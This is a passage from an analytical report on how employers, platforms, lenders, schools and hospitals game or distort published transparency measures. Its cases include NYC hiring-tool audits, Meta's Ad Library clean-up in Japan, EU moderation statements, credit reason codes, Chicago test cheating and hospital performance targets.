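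A bill introduced in the City Council in May 2026 would create an AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described the strategy of the department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, which emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November, the department had more money, more staff and a new research division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, which advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote their paper, so fines would be a considerable change.

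Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, since an employer can owe up to $1,500 per violation per day. But it could also increase the pressure to classify tools as not covered, or to choose data that produce an acceptable ratio. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the lawyers' advice out of court. An employer could use such a review to correct a poor audit, or to learn privately how damaging an accurate one would be.

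### How employers responded

There is good evidence that employers use their freedom to declare themselves outside the law, but not that they do so dishonestly. The 23 employers that said the law did not apply may have been right. The employer that kept its tools out of New York City complied with the law, and Wright and colleagues regard such decisions as a sign that the law makes firms reconsider whether they need the tools. Whether candidates benefit depends on how fairly recruiters choose without the tools, which the law does not require anyone to audit.

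The evidence of selective reporting is more direct. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, yet almost every ratio in the sample is above 0.8. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed its audit from its website. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the employer may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool in the city.

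Employers have a plausible motive for withholding an audit. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The federal age-discrimination case they cite settled for only $365,000, but an employer that expects no fine will still prefer not to publish evidence that a rejected candidate could use. The threat of federal action has weakened since they wrote, because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes. Candidates can still sue, and New York State has since amended its own discrimination law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the amendment matters to employers even though the city does not require them to act on a poor audit.

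Employers do not withhold every unfavourable result, since 53% of the published audits contain a low ratio. They may be more willing to publish a low ratio when it concerns a small group and they can attribute it to chance. The published audits probably make the tools look somewhat fairer than they are, but no one can say by how much without seeing the unpublished ones.

The audits are much less informative about the other kinds of distortion. An employer may have d-hacked by trying several samples and keeping the best, but a summary shows only the final figures. Nearly all the audits covered only sex and race, the categories the law requires, so they cannot show whether employers neglected age or disability to improve the published ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. Rounding could explain some of these mismatches,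 and they found no clear reason for others, but such mismatches are weak evidence of falsification.

The audits also cannot show that the tools improved. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the first report, and the reports did not include enough information to tell whether the vendor had changed the tool. A rise in a ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 could have come from a better tool, a different mix of applicants or a different sample. Some employers also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost the earlier figures. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, but a study that starts now cannot establish how the tools treated applicants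 before July 2023.

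## The record of advertising archives, content-moderation reasons and credit-denial notices

New York employers have published few audits, and outsiders have had little to compare them with. Platforms and lenders have produced far more material, including public archives of advertisements, hundreds of millions of reasons for removing posts, and a notice for nearly every American refused credit. In one case, internal documents show what a company's staff did to make its archive look better.

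### Meta's searches in Japan

In 2018, Meta opened its Ad Library, a searchable public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Japan has never required such a database. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to keep an archive showing each advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran and how many people it reached, until a year after it last appeared.

In 2024, Japanese users of Facebook and Instagram were seeing many scam advertisements, often with fake celebrity endorsements of investment schemes. Officials searched Meta's ad library to find out how common these advertisements were. According to internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in December 2025, the company feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser, and staff understood that officials were using the library as a "simple test" of how well Meta dealt with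 scams.

Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent, from the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100 scam advertisements, and none on the last four days.

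Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because fewer scam advertisements in the library means fewer on the platform. Meta did stop running each advertisement it deleted from the library, but the total may have fallen much less than the search results did. Nobody outside Meta knows what share of the scam advertisements the officials' usual searches would find, but suppose it is 1,000 out of 10,000. If staff delete those 1,000, the searches will find nothing, and an official who treats them as a fair sample will think Meta has solved the problem, although 9,000 scam advertisements are still running.

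Meta also changed the library so that searches show only active advertisements by default, which hides those it had already blocked. This made the results look cleaner but did not remove any scams. Another change made Meta's systems recheck every advertisement that appeared in a search. This does remove scams, but mainly those that appear in searches. Managers considered abolishing keyword searches but decided against it because they expected regulators to object.

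Meta then used the approach in other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. Each country had a list of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

A company with no archive avoids this test. When a Japanese forum on intellectual property surveyed its members about scam advertisements, those affected named Facebook and Instagram most often. The speaker who presented the results to Japan's communications ministry pointed out that people can search Meta's advertisements, so members may have named Meta's platforms more often partly because they are easier to inspect. Of the six companies with their own advertising networks that the ministry monitored in 2025 and 2026, only Meta and Google had a public archive.

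### Fraud cases as an independent measure

Japanese police record how each victim of investment fraud on social media first met the fraudster. Meta cannot improve these figures by deleting search results, so they are a better guide to whether people were safer. The table combines police figures from The Japan Times (2024) and two articles by the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Ministry questions five platforms on impersonation scam ads* (2026) and *Minister urges voluntary improvement on impersonation scam ads* (2026). Some half-year figures are approximate because they are differences between published totals.

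| Period | Investment fraud cases on social media | Cases that began with an advertisement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 3,570 | 1,840 | 52% |
| July–December 2024 | 2,840 | 1,060 | 37% |
| January–June 2025 | 2,870 | 880 | 31% |
| July–December 2025 | 6,650 | 2,910 | 44% |
| January–June 2026 | 5,890 | 2,330 | 40% |

Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, the number of cases that began with an advertisement fell by about half. This is some evidence of real improvement, because a purely cosmetic clean-up would not have reduced the number of victims. But Meta may not deserve all the credit. The ministry (2025) reports that monthly cases of investment fraud on social media, however they began, had already started to fall after April 2024. In June, the ministry also asked all the large platforms to screen advertisements better.

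Over the same period, cases that began in some other way rose from about 1,730 to 1,990. The ministry's slides *On Monitoring Issues in Digital Advertising* (2025) show that direct messages overtook advertisements as the most common first contact in July 2024. Some fraudsters had probably switched to direct messages, which advertising archives do not cover.

In July 2025, advertisements again became the most common starting point for fraud cases, this time mainly on YouTube. In 2025, 1,024 cases began on YouTube, up from 49 the year before, while cases that began on Instagram and Facebook declined. That November, a member of the ministry's working group suggested that fraudsters were leaving platforms that had tightened their controls for ones that still had gaps (minutes of the group's 14th meeting, 2025). But Google, which owns YouTube, said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of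 its advertisers, so verification alone does not keep fraudsters out.

By the first half of 2026, most of whatever Meta had achieved in 2024 was gone, and Instagram was again the leading source of cases. It accounted for 567 in six months, nearly as many as the 617 in all of 2025.

The clean-up therefore brought some real improvement, but also a good deal of distortion. Meta removed scams, and for about a year fewer people lost money to advertisements. But the number of scams found by the searches officials relied on fell to zero, while fraud from advertisements fell only by half, so the search results were no longer useful as a warning. The police figures do not show how much of the fall in fraud came from the clean-up and how much from other enforcement that Meta stepped up at the same time.

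### The rule Meta wanted to avoid

Japan did not make verification compulsory. Meta's staff noted with satisfaction that Takayuki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator in the ruling party, had said scam advertisements were already decreasing. The documents do not establish that clean search results kept Japan from requiring verification.

Since then, the ministry has relied on voluntary answers to its questions, with no penalty for refusing. Its *Monitoring of Digital Advertising: Summary* (2026) found that Google, Meta, TikTok and X had not given adequate information about the advertisements they removed. *Monitoring of Digital Advertising: Results* (2026) records that Meta supplied its figures only in confidence. The public answers were hard to compare. Google reported removing 203.5 million advertisements of every kind in 2024, while LY Corporation, which runs the messaging service LINE, reported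 receiving 16 removal requests in a year and granting them all.

Neither figure shows how many scams remained, and neither does Meta's announcement that it removed 159 million scam advertisements worldwide in 2025, reported in PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook WhatsApp* (2026). A platform can report more removals because it has become better at finding scams or because it has accepted more of them.

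In August 2026, seven Japanese ministries and agencies asked five companies to verify advertisers, identify them more clearly and respond promptly to removal requests. The request is not legally binding. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outline, it also asks the companies to report by 16 March 2027 what share of removal requests from each source they granted, how long they took and why they refused the rest. These figures would be more useful than totals, but they would cover only reported scams. The cabinet's *Priority Plan for the Realisation of a Digital Society* (2026) allows for legislation if necessary, but in November 2026 the communications minister still spoke of encouraging voluntary improvement.

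Taiwan took the stricter course and ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers. It told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan. According to Carrier Management, Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls over the following year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But it counted only those types of scam, and it had also started scanning Meta's platform with its own AI system and set up a portal for reports from the public.

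Some of the improvement in Taiwan made things worse in other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often to people elsewhere. Meta recovered much of its lost revenue, and its staff noted that the harm had also moved to those countries. Taiwan's ministry could not have detected this from its own figures, however honestly it collected them.

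Verification was also expensive, which explains why Meta preferred to search its own library. Staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels.

An outsider can check an archive by searching for things the company is unlikely to predict, such as random words, or by asking volunteers to record the advertisements they see. If the usual keyword searches find almost no scams but the volunteers still see them regularly, those searches are no longer a fair test. Under EU law, when a platform removes an advertisement for breaking the law or the platform's rules, it must delete the content and the advertiser's name from the archive but leave an entry giving the grounds for removal. Outsiders can use these entries to count removals, but not to judge whether they were justified.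 This works only if the archive is usable. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its advertising archive was slow and lacked information such as who had paid for the advertisements.

### Reasons for removing posts in the EU

The EU's database of moderation decisions opened in September 2023. Each statement of reasons in it records the restriction, the type of violation, whether software found the post or made the decision, and whether the post was illegal or broke the platform's terms. The database does not include the post, so a reader cannot tell whether the reason was good.

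In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. That is about 41 a second, so software must have written nearly all of them. The researchers compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's data the most inconsistent.

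The clearest example is X's reporting on automation. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) found that X reported no automation in any of its statements of reasons, while most decisions by the other platforms were automated. Yet X's own transparency report described using software to detect posts that broke its rules, so at least one of the two accounts is incomplete.

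Drolsbach and Pröllochs studied 156 million statements from two months. One of the most common reasons given was that the post fell outside the "scope of the platform's service", a category broad enough to cover almost anything a platform does not want to host, so a user whose post was removed for this reason learns very little. TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. It may have had more posts that broke its rules, enforced them more strictly or reported more fully, and the database cannot be used to tell which.

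Platforms have a reason to prefer vague grounds for moderating posts. If a platform declares a post illegal, it must name the law and explain how the post broke it, and the user may dispute that explanation. A reference to the platform's terms is easier to defend because the platform wrote them. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database had made moderation somewhat more transparent but left platforms wide discretion over what to disclose.

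This is weaker evidence of distortion than the Meta documents. Trujillo and colleagues found that the database's categories did not fully suit the platforms' needs, so a platform acting in good faith might also have chosen a vague one. All three studies cover the first few months, when errors were most likely. None shows that a platform changed which posts it removed to file better statements, and no comparable data exist from before September 2023.

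Since July 2025, platforms have had to use the same categories in the database and their transparency reports, so outsiders can compare the two more easily and platforms can less easily excuse a discrepancy. But if one system produces both, the same error can appear in each. Researchers could run a stronger test by asking users for their removed posts and the statements they received. With 1,000 randomly chosen posts, they could estimate the share with an unsuitable reason to within about 3 percentage points. Volunteers would not be a random sample, though, because people who thought their removal unfair would be the most likely to take part.

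### How a credit score becomes a list of reasons

An American lender that refuses an application usually chooses its reasons from a standard list of phrases called reason codes, such as "length of employment" or "limited credit experience". With a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up, the lender ranks the factors by how many points the applicant lost on each. It must first choose a baseline from which to measure the loss.

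Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 155.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who narrowly passed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of paying on time | 70 | 74 | 88 | 100 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 50 | 60 | 62 | 100 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 33 | 26 | 60 |
| Recent applications for credit | 20 | 28 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 155 | 195 | 202 | 300 |

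When she is compared with all applicants, her short credit history loses her the most points, 18, and her payment record loses her the fewest, 4. When she is compared with applicants who narrowly passed, her payment record loses her the most, 18. When she is compared with the maximum, the share of her credit limit in use loses her the most, 50.

Under the official notes to Regulation B, a lender may use either of the first two comparisons, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore tell her that she uses too much of her limit and cite either her short credit history or her payment record as the other reason. The choice affects what she does next, because she can start paying on time but can only wait for her credit history to get longer. The choice would matter less if the lender listed all four factors, but a real scorecard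 may have far more factors than a notice lists.

Lenders that use complex models must also choose how to group the inputs. Suppose eight inputs about debt each lower an applicant's score by 3 points, and one input about recent applications for credit lowers it by 10. If the lender ranks the inputs separately, recent applications come first. If it groups the eight debt inputs under one reason code, debt comes first with 24 points. Attribution methods such as SHAP calculate the points for these models, and different methods can give different results for the same applicant.

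A lender reports selectively if it tries several methods of choosing the reasons for a credit denial and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints or conceals an awkward factor. Choosing one method in advance and applying it to everyone does not distort anything, even if another method would have given different reasons, but the notices would look much the same in either case.

### Whether lenders build models to suit their notices

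There is some evidence that the duty to give reasons has influenced the models themselves, as legislators hoped. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of one lender as saying that developers choosing variables have to ask themselves, "[a]re you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?" He also reports that the rules may lead lenders to favour more interpretable models and have created a market for tools for complying with Regulation B. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, has marketed a neural network constrained so that it can produce reason codes.

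A common constraint of this kind prevents a worse input value from raising the score. Without it, if applicants with three missed payments repaid slightly better than those with two, perhaps by chance, a model might score them higher, and a refusal letter could then list too few missed payments as a reason. The constraint prevents such absurd reasons and may also make the model more reliable on new applicants. It could reduce accuracy somewhat if the pattern was real, though studies of credit data suggest that interpretable models with enough inputs lose little accuracy.

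The officer's question could lead a developer to drop a variable because it is unfair, or to replace it with another that carries the same information and sounds better in a letter. If a lender replaces an applicant's postcode with the shops where she spends money, the notice is easier to defend but the lending may hardly change. To tell which has happened, a researcher would need the models from before and after the change and the applicants' files, which lenders do not publish. The evidence therefore shows that lenders build models with the notices in mind, but not how often they do so to disguise what the models rely on.

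Credit-denial notices may not do much for applicants either. Congress also meant them to help people correct errors and improve their credit, but O'Shaughnessy cites analysts who say they are rarely consumer-friendly or easy to act on.

Federal guidance on these questions is less settled than the duty itself. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders about complicated models in a 2022 circular. In a second circular, in September 2023, it told them they could not pick the closest phrase from its sample form if that phrase did not reflect the real reason. Both circulars interpret Regulation B without changing it, and the bureau can withdraw guidance far more easily than amend a regulation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025.

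A rejected applicant can get a free copy of her credit report and check whether the facts behind the stated reasons are correct, but she can't check whether those reasons mattered most. A bank examiner with access to the model could repeat the calculation using several methods and see whether the lender's method consistently leaves out the same factor.

For mortgages, outsiders can do more to check the stated reasons. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report up to four reasons for each refusal, and the government publishes most of the data, including applicants' incomes and debt-to-income ratios. If a lender often cites too much debt when it refuses people with a ratio of 25%, but approves many others at 40%, its stated reasons deserve a closer look. The public data omit credit scores, however, so the lender may have had a good reason to refuse those applicants but reported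 the wrong one.

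## Natural experiments in schools and hospitals

Schools and hospitals offer better evidence of a rule's effects than hiring tools, content moderation or credit models do, because governments have judged schools and hospitals by published figures for decades and often began in one place before another. This allows natural experiments, in which researchers compare how much schools or hospitals changed after a rule began with how much similar ones without the rule changed over the same period. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new medical treatment, would change both by the same amount, so any difference in how much they changed is probably the rule's effect.

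### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Each spring, pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. Until 1996 the district used it mainly to inform teachers and parents of children's progress. The district then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could replace the staff of a school that did not improve. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 now needed a minimum score to advance to the next grade.

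Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had altered the answers. They had every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes, and searched for two signs. One was a large jump in scores that vanished the next year. They ranked each class's gain against all others from 0 to 1 and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

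A class that ranks at 0.95 this year, and whose pupils rank at 0.10 next year, scores 1.71. If the pupils had kept learning and ranked at 0.60, the class would score 1.06. The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half of a weak class giving the same correct answers to the last and hardest questions.

Strange answer patterns and short-lived jumps in scores can each occur without cheating. The two were almost unrelated in most classes, but jumps were much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt counted that excess as cheating. They estimated that staff cheated on at least one of the four tests in 4–5% of classes each year.

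The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses many cases. When the researchers altered three answers for a quarter of the pupils in a class, it detected the changes only 4% of the time, and with six answers altered for half the class it still missed more than 40% of cases. However, it flagged a simulated good teacher who raised scores as much as the six-answer changes did only 2% of the time.

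In 2002 the district let them test the method. They used that spring's results to pick out classes, and the district retested more than 100 of them a few weeks later under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the average gain since the previous year, in points on the test's scale. The district's average gain was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in maths.

| Type of class | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
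|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

On the first test, a parent could not have told the two kinds of class apart.

Cheating also followed the incentives, increasing after 1996 in low-scoring classes but not in those with average or better scores, which had little to fear. For a class one standard deviation below the mean, the two new policies raised the likelihood of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points, when the average likelihood was 1.1%. The district had not yet replaced the staff of any elementary school on probation, so the threat alone was enough to increase cheating. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where a teacher would have needed two sets of answers. It was about 50% more likely where teachers supervised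 their own pupils' test.

Cheating on this scale had little effect on the district's average. If 5% of classes had inflated their reading scores by 16 points, as the suspected classes did in 2002, the average would have risen by 0.8 points, about 6% of a normal year's gain. Some of the cheating also took place before the 1996 reform. Chicago's scores rose sharply after the reform, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

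### Gains that did not carry over to other tests

Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, compared Chicago's scores with their earlier trend and with those of other large midwestern cities. Maths and reading scores had improved by both comparisons. But younger pupils did no better than before on Illinois's own exam, which had much lower stakes. Jacob concluded from the answers to individual questions that pupils had become better at skills specific to the Chicago test and had tried harder.

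Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, which could take them out of the official results, and held more back before they reached a grade in which the test counted. They spent less time on science and social studies, a shift of effort that the multitask model predicts.

A low-stakes exam can understate learning, because pupils have little reason to work hard at it and it may cover different material. The usual independent measure in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in every state and has no consequences for their schools. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found that scores on several states' own tests had risen considerably faster than NAEP scores. In Texas, differences in the skills tested and the question formats could explain this gap for fourth-graders but not for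 eighth-graders.

Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, studied a test that Kentucky used to reward and penalise schools. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade maths scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on the state test and by 0.17 on NAEP. The state's rewards may not have caused even the NAEP gain, which was close to the national one.

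### Pupils near the pass mark

A school judged by the share of its pupils who pass gains nothing from helping a child who will fail anyway or one who is certain to pass. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils every year and intervene in schools where too few were proficient. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for the effects of this incentive in Chicago by comparing fifth-graders tested in 2002 with fifth-graders tested in 2001 who had the same third-grade scores.

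Pupils in the middle of the range did better under the new law, but those in the bottom fifth did not, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. The district's 1996 reform had produced a similar pattern among sixth-graders. Cheating also followed a similar pattern. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers most often altered answers for pupils somewhat below the national average, whom a few extra marks could lift above the norm.

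The pattern does not appear everywhere. Springer (2008), in *Accountability Incentives*, used fall and spring tests from a western state and found that weak pupils in schools at risk of sanctions gained more than expected, apparently without harm to stronger pupils. Chicago had unusually many pupils far below the standard, which may have made its schools more tempted to give up on them. Neal and Schanzenbach's comparison also relies on the state exam that the law had just made important, so the gains among middle-scoring pupils may be partly inflated.

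### Maths under No Child Left Behind

The law covered the whole country, so no state could serve as an untouched comparison. But it changed much less for the many states that already had similar systems. Two economists, Dee and Jacob, compared those states' NAEP scores with the scores of states that had no such system before 2002. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores in the states without earlier systems by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile.

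Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, used further data and found that maths gains were concentrated among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones, and that reading did not improve. School districts had also spent more, and schools had moved teaching time towards maths and reading. The maths result is therefore a gain in learning, but it includes whatever the extra money achieved and came partly from teaching time taken from other subjects.

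The two groups of states might have diverged even without the law. To check this, Wong, Cook and Steiner (2015) also compared public schools with private ones, which the law did not cover, and they too found gains in maths but not in reading.

Score inflation and real learning can occur together. A teacher who drills pupils for the state's maths test may teach them some mathematics that NAEP also covers, along with tricks that help only on the state's test. According to *Policy Dialogue* (2022), two decades of argument about test-based accountability have produced nothing close to a consensus. This may be partly because each side can cite a different test.

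### Published death rates in heart surgery

New York State started publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, hospital by hospital, in 1990, and later did the same for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. A surgeon who takes on very ill patients will lose more of them, so New York adjusted each rate for the patients' condition:

adjusted rate = (actual rate / expected rate) × state average

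The expected rate comes from a statistical model of the illnesses that the hospital records for each patient.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues, 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. The actual death rate fell only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The rest of the improvement came from a rise in the expected death rate, from 2.62% to 3.54%, because patients appeared sicker in their records.

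*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. Some patients may have been sicker, but the paper attributed about two fifths of the fall in the adjusted death rate to changes in how often hospitals recorded a few such conditions. When a hospital starts recording real illnesses it used to overlook, its adjusted death rate falls without any falsification or any benefit to its patients.

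Surgeons could also refuse the riskiest cases. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Patients whom a surgeon refuses to operate on do not appear in that surgeon's results. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) therefore followed all elderly patients on Medicare (the public insurance programme for older Americans) who had had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, since surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states between 1987 and 1994, and measured how ill patients were by the amount spent on their hospital care in the previous year, which a surgeon cannot alter by recording more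 diagnoses.

By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons performed slightly more operations, but the extra ones were on healthier people. Severely ill patients had fewer operations, and hospitals instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Publishing did have a benefit, since very ill patients became more likely to go to a hospital suited to them. On balance, though, Dranove and colleagues found higher costs and worse health, particularly for sicker patients, and concluded that the report cards did harm at least in the short run.

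Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a much more favourable view. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and they saw no sign that patients were losing access to surgery or leaving the state for it. However, these death rates cover only patients who had the operation, so they would also have fallen if surgeons had turned the sickest away. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) found a comparable fall in Massachusetts, which published no report cards. Surgery was improving quickly in those years, and the report cards probably account for only part of New York's decline.

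Report cards seem to change quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) draws this conclusion from work by Chen and Meinecke and by Dranove and colleagues. A regulator that kept the figures private might avoid the patient selection but also lose the improvement in quality.

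### Penalties for readmissions

Since October 2012, Medicare has paid less to hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of leaving. The penalties, part of a law passed in 2010, first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty was initially 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments for inpatient care and rose to 3% two years later.

Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, reported that readmissions for the conditions subject to penalties fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while those for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. Relative to their starting levels, the two rates fell by similar amounts, 17% and 14%, so the difference of 1.5 percentage points between the declines may not be an effect of the penalties.

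The suspected relabelling of returning patients as "under observation", which does not count as a readmission, explains little of the fall in readmissions. Observation stays rose from 2.6% to 4.7% of discharges for the penalised conditions, but the hospitals that cut readmissions most were not the ones where observation stays grew most.

Changes in diagnosis coding explain more of the fall in readmissions. The penalties depend on readmission rates adjusted for how ill patients are, much as New York adjusted its death rates. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) noted that Medicare's electronic claim form had begun to accept more diagnoses per patient at about the same time. Hospitals filled in the extra spaces, which made their patients look sicker and lowered the adjusted readmission rate. Correcting for this removed 48% of the fall. Once the researchers also allowed for different starting rates,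 they could no longer distinguish the decline at penalised hospitals from that in the comparison groups. The new form alone would have produced much of this effect, even if hospitals had not planned it.

Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) found that hospitals at high risk of a penalty cut readmissions more than those at low risk. Gupta attributed a little over half of the high-risk group's extra reduction to better care and the rest to emergency departments admitting fewer returning patients. Deaths after heart attacks also fell at these hospitals.

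Other researchers feared that hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. Ankur Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018, *JAMA Cardiology*) studied 115,245 heart failure patients and found that 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0% to 18.4% after the penalties began, while 30-day deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) examined about eight million hospital stays and found that deaths after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attack. The increase was mostly among patients whom hospitals had not readmitted, as one would expect if the penalties had caused it.

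The main evidence against this explanation is timing. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge for heart failure had been increasing before Congress passed the law, and that the trend did not change when the penalties were announced or introduced. Deaths inside hospitals were falling over the same years, so some patients may have died at home or in a hospice instead. Hospitals had also begun to treat milder cases without admitting them, so the patients they did admit were sicker on average.

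Both sides used national data in which every ordinary hospital faced the penalties, so neither had a clean comparison group. There is therefore only weak evidence that the penalties caused deaths, or that they caused most of the fall in readmissions, which the government had often credited to them.

### Waiting-time targets in England

Around 2000, patients in England could wait well over a year for routine surgery. The government set a maximum wait and lowered it from 18 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2003, 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", the government also published a star rating for each hospital, and managers of poorly rated ones could lose their jobs.

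Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of gaming from official inspections and inquiries:

- Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records.
- About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times so that more fell within the eight-minute target for life-threatening calls.
- An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by postponing follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 people lost some of their sight as a result.
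- When the government announced the week in which it would measure waits in emergency departments, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for that week.

These cases include falsification, effort shifting and test-specific behaviour, but they do not show how common each was. The 6,000 records were about 0.6% of a national waiting list of roughly a million, though a much larger share of the people who had waited longest. Bevan and Hood had a better check for emergency departments, an independent survey of patients. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients surveyed said so. Some patients will have misjudged the time, but probably not enough to explain the whole 19-point gap.

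*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland, which has the same kind of health service but did not adopt the targets. It examines the shares of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 and 12 months. The share of long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished figures, although the size of the effect differed between the two.

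Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, examined whether English hospitals had neglected less closely monitored aspects of care. They again compared England with Scotland and English hospitals with one another. Waiting times had fallen, and they found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from other work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

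Their results are compatible with Bevan and Hood's. The 25 patients in Bristol would hardly change an average over all English hospitals, and neglect can go unseen if no one records the outcome. Many patients suffered appalling care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust between 2005 and 2009, and a public inquiry later blamed managers who had put targets and finances ahead of patients. But cases like these come to light because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to the typical hospital.

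A later study of the four-hour target in emergency departments, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), found that the target distorted medical decisions but benefited the patients affected. An abnormal number of patients left just before the four hours were up. Doctors had evidently sped up treatment to meet the deadline, and they admitted more people to the wards, partly to get them out of the department in time. The affected patients waited 19 minutes less on average, and their death rate fell by 14%.

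### How much of each improvement was real

The table pairs each reported improvement with a measure that the people under pressure could influence less easily. The last column is only a rough guide.

| Reported improvement | More independent measure | Share that holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago test scores after 1996 | Illinois state exam | None for younger pupils |
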